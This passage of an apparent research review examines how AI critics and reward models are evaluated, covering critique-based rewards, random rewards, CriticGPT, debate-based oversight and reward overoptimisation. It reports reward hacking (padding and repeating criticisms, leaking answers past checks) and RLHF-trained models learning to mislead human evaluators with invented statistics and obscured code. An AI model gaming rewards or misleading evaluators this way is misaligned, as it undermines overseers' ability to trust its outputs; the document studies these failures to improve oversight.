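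The researchers trained the same Qwen3-8B policy with several reward models. "Choice-only" versions had learned from a reward for the right choice, and "R-Align" versions had earned that reward only if the reasoning also matched the reference. The policy averaged 53.9 before training:

| Reward model | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Fidelity on HelpSteer3 | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 30.6% | about 54.8 (inferred) |
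| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| 8B, choice-only | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| 14B, choice-only | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

Across these reward models, accuracy correlated with the policy's score at 0.366, and fidelity at 0.947. The paper doesn't report how many models it used to calculate the correlations, or a final score for RRM-32B's policy. But five of its six published correlations, which cover three benchmarks, fit the seven models in the table if that policy averaged about 54.8.

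There are only seven reward models, and RRM-32B alone accounts for most of the contrast between accuracy and fidelity. Its accuracy was above average, but the policy trained with it did by far the worst. Without RRM-32B, the correlations are about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Fidelity's is still higher, but six models are too few to establish a difference of that size.

RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had almost the same accuracy on all three benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily in training with either of them. But the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse. A developer who looked only at accuracy or training reward would have missed the problem, but RRM-32B's lower fidelity score (30.6%, compared with 44.5% for Qwen3-14B) would have been a warning.

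Training a reward model on choices alone can make its reasoning worse. It raised the 14B model's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of correct choices with unsound reasoning from 40.0% to 46.9%. R-Align cut that share to 29.2%. Some of this improvement may only be imitation of Gemini, which wrote the reference explanations for both training and testing. Gemini had the lowest rate of unsound reasoning when it acted as the reward model, 5.6%, as expected since it was judged against its own explanations. The policy results are better evidence that R-Align works, because they don't depend on those references.

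Those results are also limited, because the average outcome largely reflects judge models' scores for the text of the policy's answers. Compared with the untrained policy, the policy trained with the 14B R-Align model gained a great deal on three chat benchmarks that use judge models, including a rise from 26.5 to 60.2 on Arena-Hard. On the five benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and exact instructions, it lost between 0.4 and 1.4 points. R-Align still did better than choice-only training on both kinds of test, by about four points on chat and one on the rest.

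### Rewarding agreement with human critiques

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reward a reward model for making the same points as a human critic, much as Li and colleagues do in EnGRICH. They begin with the same problem as Lai and colleagues. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the better of two answers, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 44% for a specialised 7B reward model.

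To find an automatic check for critiques, they labelled 49 critiques by hand and compared several methods with their labels. One method asks a model directly whether the critique is right. Another has the model extract the main points of the human critique and the generated one and calculates the F1 of their overlap:

| Model doing the check | Direct judgement | F1 against the human critique |
|---|---|---|
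| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

The human critique helped every model. However, GPT-4o mini's 27% on a yes-or-no question suggests that it approved nearly everything and that most of the critiques were wrong. If so, rejecting every critique would have matched 73% of the labels, so the last column is less impressive than it looks. GPT-5 mini would be only six critiques ahead of that rule, on a small sample.

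Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5 mini because it costs less. The reward model earns 1 for a right choice, plus a bonus if the F1 is above 0.5, and 0 for a wrong choice. Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training examples had human critiques, so a second model learned to predict the bonus for the rest. It needed constant updating because the reward model's critiques changed during training. In an earlier trial, giving the bonus only on examples with human critiques worked worse than giving no bonus.

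A comparison model had the same training without the bonus. The results for the 7B versions are:

| Test | Choice-only reward | With critique bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Right choices, average of seven benchmarks | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| Best of 8 answers, MATH-500 | 66.0% | 67.6% |
| Best of 8 answers, HumanEval+ (programming) | 75.0% | 86.0% |
| Revised answers, MATH-500 | 67.0% | 68.4% |
| Revised answers, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 87.2% |
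| Head-to-head wins of the trained policies | 39.4% | 52.3% |

The paper reports the first figure in the last column as 64.8%, but the seven benchmark results it lists average 63.4%. The gain in accuracy is therefore 1.9 points, not 3.2.

That gain is small for such a complex method, but the outcome tests support the method more strongly. On HumanEval+, the policy alone solved 77.1% of the problems. When the choice-only reward model picked from two, four or eight answers, the policy solved 76.3%, 75.8% and 75.0%. With the critique-bonus model, the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 86.0%. The policy trained with the bonus model also beat the one trained with the choice-only model by an average of 13 points across four judge models, with margins ranging from 5 to 23 points.

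The revision test is closest to the outcome scores used for critics. The bonus model picked the two best answers, each reward model wrote critiques of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new answer using only the critiques. The comparison is fair because both reward models critiqued the same answers. But no run tested revision without a critique, so the bonus model's choice of answers may explain most of the gain. If the two answers came from the same eight candidates as in the best-of-8 test, the bonus model's first choice solved 86.0% of the programming problems. Revising with its critiques would then have raised that score by about one point, and revising with the choice-only model's critiques would have lowered it by nearly four.

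This is the strongest evidence so far for scoring critiques against references. Human critiques evidently contain information that a bare preference does not, and a reward model can learn from it. But the evidence that this information is useful comes from solved problems and better policies. The researchers found that similarity to human critiques had gone up for the wrong reasons, so a higher similarity score would not have shown that the information was useful.

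### Padding and repetition

Wang and colleagues first rewarded recall instead of F1. Recall doesn't penalize extra criticisms, so the reward model learned to list many of them, which raised its chance of including the right ones. Its training reward rose while its accuracy on the benchmarks fell.

F1 also counts precision, so padding lowers the score. In longer training runs, the reward model learned to repeat the same criticism instead. Its answers became extremely long and its critique reward kept rising, but it made fewer correct choices.

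Repeating a point can increase a critique's reward without making the critique more useful. Suppose the human critique makes one main point, and the generated critique makes that point and two irrelevant ones. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1, and F1 is exactly 0.5, which is not enough for the bonus. If the generated critique repeats the good point and the checking model counts it twice, precision rises to 2/4 and F1 to 0.67, which is enough for the full bonus.

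The researchers closed this one loophole by telling the checking model to look for repeated arguments first. They found the loophole only because they were also tracking correct choices and benchmark results, since the similarity score alone would have looked like steady progress.

### When random rewards work

If the final test is whether the policy improves, a reward with no information in it should fail. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), it sometimes passed. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 and gained the following number of percentage points:

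| The reward is 1 if... | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| the answer is right | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| the answer matches the model's own most common answer | +27.1 | |
| the answer matches a chosen wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| the answer contains the box that marks a final result | +13.8 | +10.3 |

Assigning rewards by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain on MATH-500 that correct labels did. Random rewards can't have taught the model any mathematics, so training must have brought out something the model could already do.

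One candidate is what Shao and colleagues call code reasoning, in which the model works through a problem by writing a program that it cannot run. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. During training with spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose to over 90%.

Code reasoning explains only part of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards. If the success rates with and without code had stayed the same, answering with code every time would have raised accuracy by 11.5 points, to 60.9%. Something else must have improved too, possibly how often the model put its final answer in a box, since a reward for that alone added 13.8 points.

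Random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction, even though on average they should raise and lower each word's probability equally. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a limit in the training algorithm GRPO on how much any probability can change in one round. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 0.9 has a lower limit of 0.72 and an upper limit of 1.08. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping sometimes stops the word from becoming less likely but never from becoming more likely. Over many rounds, the model drifts towards what it already tended to do, which raises accuracy if those habits lead to right answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is.

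Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeats the experiments with random and inverted rewards and attributes such unreliable results to data contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches for the layers that switch the model from reasoning to memory. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what the paper sets out to show.

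Results on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended, give the suspicion some support. Correct labels had a clear advantage on this test, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But the test has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

The effect also depends on the model. Random and wrong rewards seldom helped models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues also tried two published training methods that use very few labels or none. Both worked as well as training on correct labels for Qwen models but often did nothing for others.

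An improved policy is therefore not enough to validate a reward. If a new reward model adds 20 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a random reward would have done as well. The fair measure is the gain over a random reward with the same policy and training, just as a critique has to do better than a generic message. Correct labels add 29.1 points on MATH-500, which is 7.7 more than a random reward adds. Testing the reward on several model families is a further safeguard.

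Neither Lai and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report a run with random rewards, and both used policies from the Qwen family. Wang and colleagues' policy even descends from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The gains over the untrained policy in both studies could therefore include some improvement that any reward would have produced. The differences between reward models within each study are more trustworthy, because each reward model was used to train the same policy in the same way, and any improvement that doesn't depend on the reward's information should appear in every run.

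## When the feedback goes to a person

A person who reads a critique may use it to judge someone else's work, to revise their own or to do better next time. An evaluator can score the outcome of each use. Reading a critique can't be undone, so researchers usually give the same work to different people, some with the critique and some without.

### Finding more flaws

Saunders and colleagues ran this comparison in 2022 with three kinds of summary. A model wrote the first kind, people wrote the second honestly, and people wrote the third with a flaw they tried to hide. For each summary, one reviewer worked alone and another could use or edit eight critiques from a model. Reviewers who had the critiques found about 50% more flaws in about the same time.

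A longer list of flaws could contain more false ones, so the people who had hidden the flaws checked what the reviewers found in those summaries. Reviewers with help found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, against 27% without. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed (71% against 73%), so the average number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary.

People rated the model's critiques as helpful much less often than human-written ones. Scoring the critiques by how they read would therefore have ranked the model below a human critic, but its critiques helped reviewers find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

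Reviewers with help were also harsher. They criticised 78% of the model's own summaries and gave them an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 54% and 5.6 for reviewers without help. The lower ratings weren't necessarily more accurate, because the model had to produce critiques even for flawless summaries.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to criticise programs. Contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and recorded each one. CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than other contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. But it also reported more nonexistent bugs.

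In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they reported fewer false bugs than it did, partly because they often deleted its comments. Overall, contractors with help beat those without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit.

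In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported one, a second contractor read the critique and agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out. Some of the difference may come from CriticGPT picking out worse answers, and some from contractors being persuaded by the critiques.

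CriticGPT was meant to improve the human feedback used to train other models. The ideal test would train one policy on feedback from people who had critiques and another on feedback from people who didn't, but McAleese and colleagues found this too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but warned that a critic could also introduce consistent errors. They did not know how many false bugs were worth accepting for each real one.

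### Approval and correctness

Asking people whether they like feedback is much easier than testing what it fixes. In *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) built a system that criticises draft surveys. One draft question asked how often people encountered content made with AI. The system pointed out that the answers would also depend on how well people recognise such content. The 12 researchers who tried the system on their own studies found it useful and time-saving. This criticism seems right, but a stronger test would give the original and revised questions to real participants and compare the quality of the data.

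Approval becomes less reliable when a model trains on it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with rewards designed to resemble human judgement. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer. In the other, the model wrote a program, which evaluators could test for up to ten minutes.

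| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that people approved | Wrong human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators were not very accurate to begin with, and in the second case they ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

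The trained models had learned to write more convincing wrong answers. On the reading task, they invented plausible statistics and argued more consistently. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on a few tests of their own. In one example, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but was more obviously wrong.

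When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward was the cause. The effect size may differ today, since these were small models from 2023 and the evaluators had little time.

A critic trained on approval could learn the same tricks. CriticGPT's reward model learned from contractors' ratings, but most of the programs contained a known bug, so the contractors had at least one fact to check each critique against. They agreed with one another more often when they knew about a bug, and critics trained without the added bugs performed much worse. But knowing about one real bug doesn't help a contractor decide whether the critique's other claims are true.

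### Evidence without a verdict

How an AI system presents its feedback also affects how well people use it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked 1,918 sentences from the AI model Gemini for factual errors. A fact-checking model was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Letting people decide those sentences and the model decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

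The researchers then gave people different amounts of help from the model. Showing its label, explanation and confidence made people rely on it too much. Showing only search results and quotations worked better and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. If the model's ratings of the other sentences stayed the same, people's accuracy on the 280 difficult ones must have risen from about 71% to 85%.

This suggests that a critic's most complete critique may not be the most useful to a person. The clear verdict and full explanation were the parts that misled people when the model was wrong, though a judge reading the text might prefer a critique that has both.

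People can also judge a critique of a critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that this helped and suggests that people find it easier to compare two arguments than to judge a piece of work by itself.

### Agent score difference

A person's accuracy can also be a misleading outcome to measure. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, give the example of a judge who believes whatever an AI says. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to argue for on grade-school mathematics problems, it chose the right one over 90% of the time. The trusting judge would therefore be over 90% accurate without checking anything, but would be no protection against an AI that lied.

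Their alternative is the agent score difference, which measures how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth. The AI argues for the right answer in one run and for the wrong answer in another. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the judge gives to the right answer in the first run, and *p*₀ the probability that the judge gives to the wrong answer in the second. The agent score difference is

log *p*₁ − log *p*₀

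If the judge believes the truthful AI with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the score is the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities, about 0.29. The probabilities need not add up to 1 because they come from separate runs. The trusting judge believes both AIs with probability 1, so its score is 0.

The experiments used a version based on squared errors, which avoids infinite scores. The paper's formula for it simplifies:

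−[(*p*₁ − 1)² + *p*₀²] + [*p*₁² + (*p*₀ − 1)²] = 2(*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Half the score is therefore the gap between the two probabilities. The results were:

| What the judge sees | Agent score difference | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| An argument for one answer | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| One adviser, whom the judge can question | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| A debate between two AIs | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |

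The first row is the control, where the judge gets no help. Debate beat it by 0.13 to 0.19, a modest gain compared with the total score. Reading one argument made no difference, and questioning a single adviser made the judge much easier to mislead.

The same method could test critics. One critic would argue that a right answer is right, another that it is wrong, and the evaluator would measure how much people believed each. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge instead of people, tested only 100 grade-school problems, and told the AIs to argue for false answers. A model with its own reasons to deceive might do so differently.

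### What running the code adds

People who use coding agents often have to approve a program change, or patch, that comes with a confident summary. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with older or smaller language models, instead of people, as the reviewers. The results still show what evaluators can learn by labelling each patch as passing or failing the official tests.

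Of 154 patches from GPT-5.4, 101 failed those tests, most often because something was missing. One patch was supposed to make a function reject any value other than True or False, but the function still accepted 1. The patch checked whether the value was in the list (True, False), and Python treats 1 as equal to True. The patch changed the right line and came with a new test, so a reviewer could easily approve it.

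The labels let Guo and colleagues measure two rates: how often reviewers rejected defective patches and how often they rejected acceptable ones. They first gave the reviewers an organised list of the changes, the requirements and possible omissions, none of it checked. They then added the results of the official tests. On 122 patches that had played no part in designing the method, the rejection rates for four of the six reviewers were:

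| Reviewer | Unchecked evidence: defective / acceptable | With test results: defective / acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% / 75% | 98% / 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% / 44% | 91% / 47% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% / 19% | 90% / 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% / 62% | 100% / 0% |

With unchecked evidence, the reviewers could hardly tell good patches from bad ones. GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the defects but also rejected 62% of the acceptable patches. Llama rejected acceptable patches slightly more often than defective ones.

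The near-perfect scores in the last column are less impressive than they look, because the reviewers only had to read the results of the same tests that had determined which patches were defective. Even so, Qwen 2.5 72B rejected almost half of the acceptable patches.

Developers usually don't have official tests for a new task, so Guo and colleagues tried a system that writes its own tests and leaves unresolved cases to Llama. On 121 of the patches, it caught 76% of the defects but rejected 66% of the acceptable patches, and 33% of its decisions were wrong. Only 32 of those patches were acceptable, so a useless reviewer that rejected every patch would have been wrong just 26% of the time. This is a good reason to report the share of defects caught and the share of acceptable patches rejected instead of overall accuracy.

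The generated tests were better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Of the patches that failed a test, 82% were defective, but of those that passed, only 30% were correct, little more than the 26% expected of patches picked at random. A person could reasonably use a failed test as a critique, but a passed test gives little reason to approve a patch.

### Did AI feedback improve peer reviews?

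*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest trial here, in which reviewers for ICLR 2025, an AI conference, could revise their reviews after receiving AI feedback. The researchers randomly divided the submitted papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. The system looked for vague comments, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore its advice.

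The feedback clearly caused many revisions. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the 22,364 in the control group. That 17-point gap may be slightly too large, because the first figure leaves out reviews that the system classified as needing no feedback. But even if none of those were revised, the rate among all reviews assigned to receive feedback would be 22.4%, which is still 13 points higher than in the control group.

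It is less clear that the reviews got better. Reviews assigned to receive feedback grew by an average of 14 words more than those in the control group. Reviewers who revised after feedback added an average of 80 words, but they chose to revise and may have been more conscientious anyway.

Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with their earlier versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had selected reviews where the reviewer had followed more than 60% of the advice, so the result is weak evidence about the average review that received feedback. The comparison also had no control, and people might usually prefer a revised review to its first draft even when the reviewer had no AI help.

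The preference may partly reflect length. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) lengthened ten reviews without adding content, then randomly assigned evaluators to read the short or long versions. *WarrantScore* (2026) cites this experiment as showing that experts tend to rate padded reviews higher.

Two examples from ICLR show how different the revisions could be. One reviewer objected that a paper's theorems relied on a strong assumption. Prompted by the system to explain why this mattered, the reviewer cited earlier work that avoided the assumption and explained what the authors could add. Another reviewer complained that a paper tested only one kind of visual task. The system suggested two questions to ask the authors, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word. Both count as revisions that used the feedback, but only the first contains new thinking by the reviewer.

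Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviewers assigned to receive feedback, and those reviewers wrote 5.5% longer answers. The extra length could mean a more productive discussion or just more questions to deal with. The feedback had no significant effect on whether papers were accepted. Because the assignment was random, blinded experts could compare a sample of reviews from both groups, or check which group's papers improved more.

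### Immediate and lasting effects

Feedback can also change what people do after it stops. The psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 effects from earlier research in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (1996). On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, but more than a third of the effects were negative.

Chance explains some of the negative effects, but probably not most of them. The analysis covered about 23,700 observations, or 39 per effect. If feedback always had a true effect of 0.41 and every comparison had 39 observations, roughly one in ten effects would be negative by chance. Kluger and DeNisi argue that feedback works less well when it shifts people's attention from the task to themselves. If they are right, a remark about a student's ability may do harm where a remark about a missing step would help.

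Feedback that improves people's work on the current task may leave them doing worse later without it. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey to practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutor version that gave hints designed by teachers, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor version by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the tutor version scored about the same as them.

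An evaluator using only practice scores would have ranked both AI systems above no help, but neither improved the exam results. Many students had used the ordinary chatbot to get answers, which raises a practice score much as a critique containing the answer raises a reviser's score. To find out whether feedback teaches anything, an evaluator has to test people again without it. Counting the review comments that developers act on has the same limitation, because it doesn't show whether they avoid the mistake next time.

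The value of help can also change as people gain experience. Jain and colleagues found that showing evidence stopped helping their fact-checkers once they had improved with practice, and that forms of help that pushed people towards an answer became harmful. A tool that helps new users in a short trial could therefore make experienced users perform worse.

Some effects of feedback begin before anyone receives it. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), people wrote captions for a bonus that depended on a grade from either ChatGPT or a human. ChatGPT graded all the captions and gave lower scores to those whose writers expected it to grade them. Comparing two sets of comments on the finished captions would miss this effect.

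## How outcome scores are gamed

A critic can raise an outcome score by giving the reviser the answer. The score can also rise if the critic ignores the draft and solves the problem itself, or if the final check accepts work it should reject.

### Handing over the answer

In the counting problem, the critique "The answer is 47" gets full marks with any reviser that copies it, even though it doesn't mention the double count. If the critic copied the 47 from an answer key during training, it will have nothing to copy in real use. If it worked out the 47 itself, the user gets a correct answer, but the score measures how well the critic solves problems rather than the quality of its feedback.

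*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a 4-billion-parameter model rewrites a question and a second model, the solver, answers the new version. The rewriter gets a score of 1 if the answer is right. It has no access to the answer key, but it can solve the question and include its own answer in the new wording, so the system has a penalty for this. A model that criticises answers has the same incentive to give its own answer when it is scored this way.

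The test for leaks uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a right answer *y*\* of *L* tokens after a question *q*, it is

PPL(*y*\* | *q*) = exp(−(1/*L*) × log P(*y*\* | *q*))

where P is the probability that a judge model gives to the answer. A perplexity of 1 means that the judge is certain, and 4 means that it is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. With *x* as the original question and *x*′ as the rewritten one, the rewriter's reward is

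1[the solver is right] − λ × 1[PPL(*y*\* | *x*) / PPL(*y*\* | *x*′) > τ]

Each bracketed term is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Zhou and colleagues set λ to 1 and τ to 5, so a rewrite loses its entire reward if it reduces how surprising the right answer is by more than a factor of five.

One test question asks for the number of real roots of an equation, which is 7. The answer's perplexity is 35.81 without a hint and 2.05 with the hint that it equals 2³ − 1. This ratio of 17.5 triggers the penalty. A simple search for the answer would have missed the leak because the digit 7 never appears in the hint.

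The test can miss rewrites that give away the answer to a multiple-choice question. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so the ratio can never exceed the answer's starting perplexity. If the judge divides its probability evenly among four options, the right answer starts with a perplexity of 4. A rewrite that names it outright then reaches a ratio of at most 4 and escapes the penalty. Three of RealCritic's eight tasks are multiple choice, so this test would offer little protection there.

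Partial solutions are harder to classify. In one example, Zhou and colleagues rewrite a question asking for the sum of the multiples of 3 between 100 and 200 so that it asks for the sum of a series from 102 to 198 in steps of 3. They present this as removing ambiguity, but the rewrite also does a step of the work. Critiques are even harder to classify, since a good critique should make the right answer more predictable. "You counted the six multiples of 15 twice" leaves the reviser one subtraction away from the right answer, 47, and a strict threshold might penalize it as a leak.

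A threshold of 5 caught about 87% of the leaks planted in mathematics questions, while a threshold of 10 caught only half. A model in training may find leaks that the researchers didn't think to plant. Training without the penalty produced an early surge that looked like faster progress, but it lowered later accuracy by 0.6 to 2.2 points.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the rewriter with seven solvers that were not used in its training, and all of them improved, by 1.7 to 5.5 points on average. This is good evidence against tricks that work on only one solver, but weaker evidence against leakage, since any solver can copy an answer. The smallest gain was for Qwen3-8B, a larger version of the model behind the rewriter. This would be expected if part of the benefit came from the rewriter solving the problems itself, although a strong solver also has less room to improve.

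### Solving the problem afresh

Tang and colleagues foresaw that a model in RealCritic might skip the critique and write a new solution. They adjusted the prompt to discourage this and designed a post-check in which Qwen2.5-32B reads the question, the draft and the critique. It marks the output as unqualified if the model solved the problem before criticising the draft, or if it found errors but worked around them with its own solution. Experts then reviewed 100 critiques and found that 98% followed the required format, so the researchers left the post-check out of the scoring.

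That figure suggests that the text is in the right order, but it doesn't show what produced the correction. A model can solve the problem privately, compare its answer with the draft and then write a critique that explains the difference. This is especially concerning with reasoning models such as o1-mini. The sample also contained too few violations to show whether the post-check can detect them, because a checker that approved everything would have been right 98% of the time.

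A stricter test would use problems that the critic repeatedly fails to solve without a draft. If it can still fix draft solutions to those problems, its own ability to solve them is unlikely to be the reason.

### Tests that reward their own design

Some tests in the c-CRAB code review benchmark accept only one way of fixing a fault. Using such a test as a training reward would teach the critic to recommend the fix the test accepts.

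A second benchmark of a different design can expose this. WebLoop, the method in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, trains one model to write web pages, criticise them and revise them, with browser tests as the reward. The training tests follow the same design as those in a benchmark called WebRise. The other benchmark, WebGen-Bench, has its own tests and its own software for building the sites:

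| Training of a 9B model | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 23.5 |
| Writing pages | 36.9 | 23.0 |
| Writing and revising, without critiques | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Writing, criticising and revising | 41.5 | 38.9 |

Training the model only to write pages raised its WebRise score by almost seven points but did not improve its WebGen-Bench score, so some of the WebRise gain may reflect familiarity with that kind of test. Critiques also look much more useful on WebGen-Bench, where they add 12.2 points, than on WebRise, where they add 1.5. Part of the difference between the benchmarks may come from how well the pages suit each benchmark's software.

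### Right answers by the wrong route

Even a perfectly accurate answer key can give credit for poor reasoning. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for answers that models had reached by guessing, searching or recalling a formula when the problem called for a derivation. Among 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, a panel of judge models found such shortcuts behind 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's right answers, 21.0% of GPT-5.5's and 44.1% of the much older GPT-4.1's. When wrong answers are included, shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems and 37.4% of solutions to the hardest.

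Some shortcuts still produce reliable answers. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried primes near it until a product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the model did no number theory. But a whole number has only one set of prime factors, so the match proves the answer. Someone who needs the factors can use the answer, though the result is little evidence that the model can reason about primes.

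These rates are uncertain. Experts labelled 300 solutions, and the judges missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. If these error rates held everywhere, the judges would report too many shortcuts in any set of solutions where the true rate was below about 30%. The published rates are therefore not necessarily lower bounds, although Ren and colleagues conclude that they are because the judges flagged slightly fewer solutions than the experts did. The 2.2% rate on easy problems shows that false alarms are rarer there, but nobody knows how common they are for each model.

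The researchers also told models to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. With the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. Right answers reached without a shortcut fell from 34.7% to 31.3%, which accounts for about two-fifths of the drop in accuracy.

A critique can make the correct answer easier to guess. On a question with four options, learning that one is wrong raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%. On a yes-or-no question, learning that an answer is wrong reveals the correct one.

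### Overoptimisation

A score from a reward model or a judge can be useful at first and become misleading as optimisation continues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used these proxies to select or train policies, and tracked the true score.

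They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-*N* selection, the divergence is log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*. The true score, starting from 0, followed these curves:

best-of-*N*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α sets how steeply the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both values differ between the two methods. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-*N* and at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

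Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 in best-of-*N* selection, and that the proxy score simply equals *d*. (The real proxy scores were only roughly linear.) Then:

| Answers to choose from | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score rises all the way down the table, but the true score peaks at 148 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a lower true score than choosing from 10.

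Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the usual range, and the proxy may go on rewarding length far beyond it. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking the highest score partly selects for lucky noise, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy but still rises. With equal variance in the true score and the noise, half of each gain in the proxy is real.

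Larger proxies and more training data gave better true scores. The usual penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping training early, though this may depend on the training settings. The true score peaked at almost the same KL distance for a larger policy as for a smaller one. The "true" scores in these experiments came from a model too, so the curves don't measure any gap between that model and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

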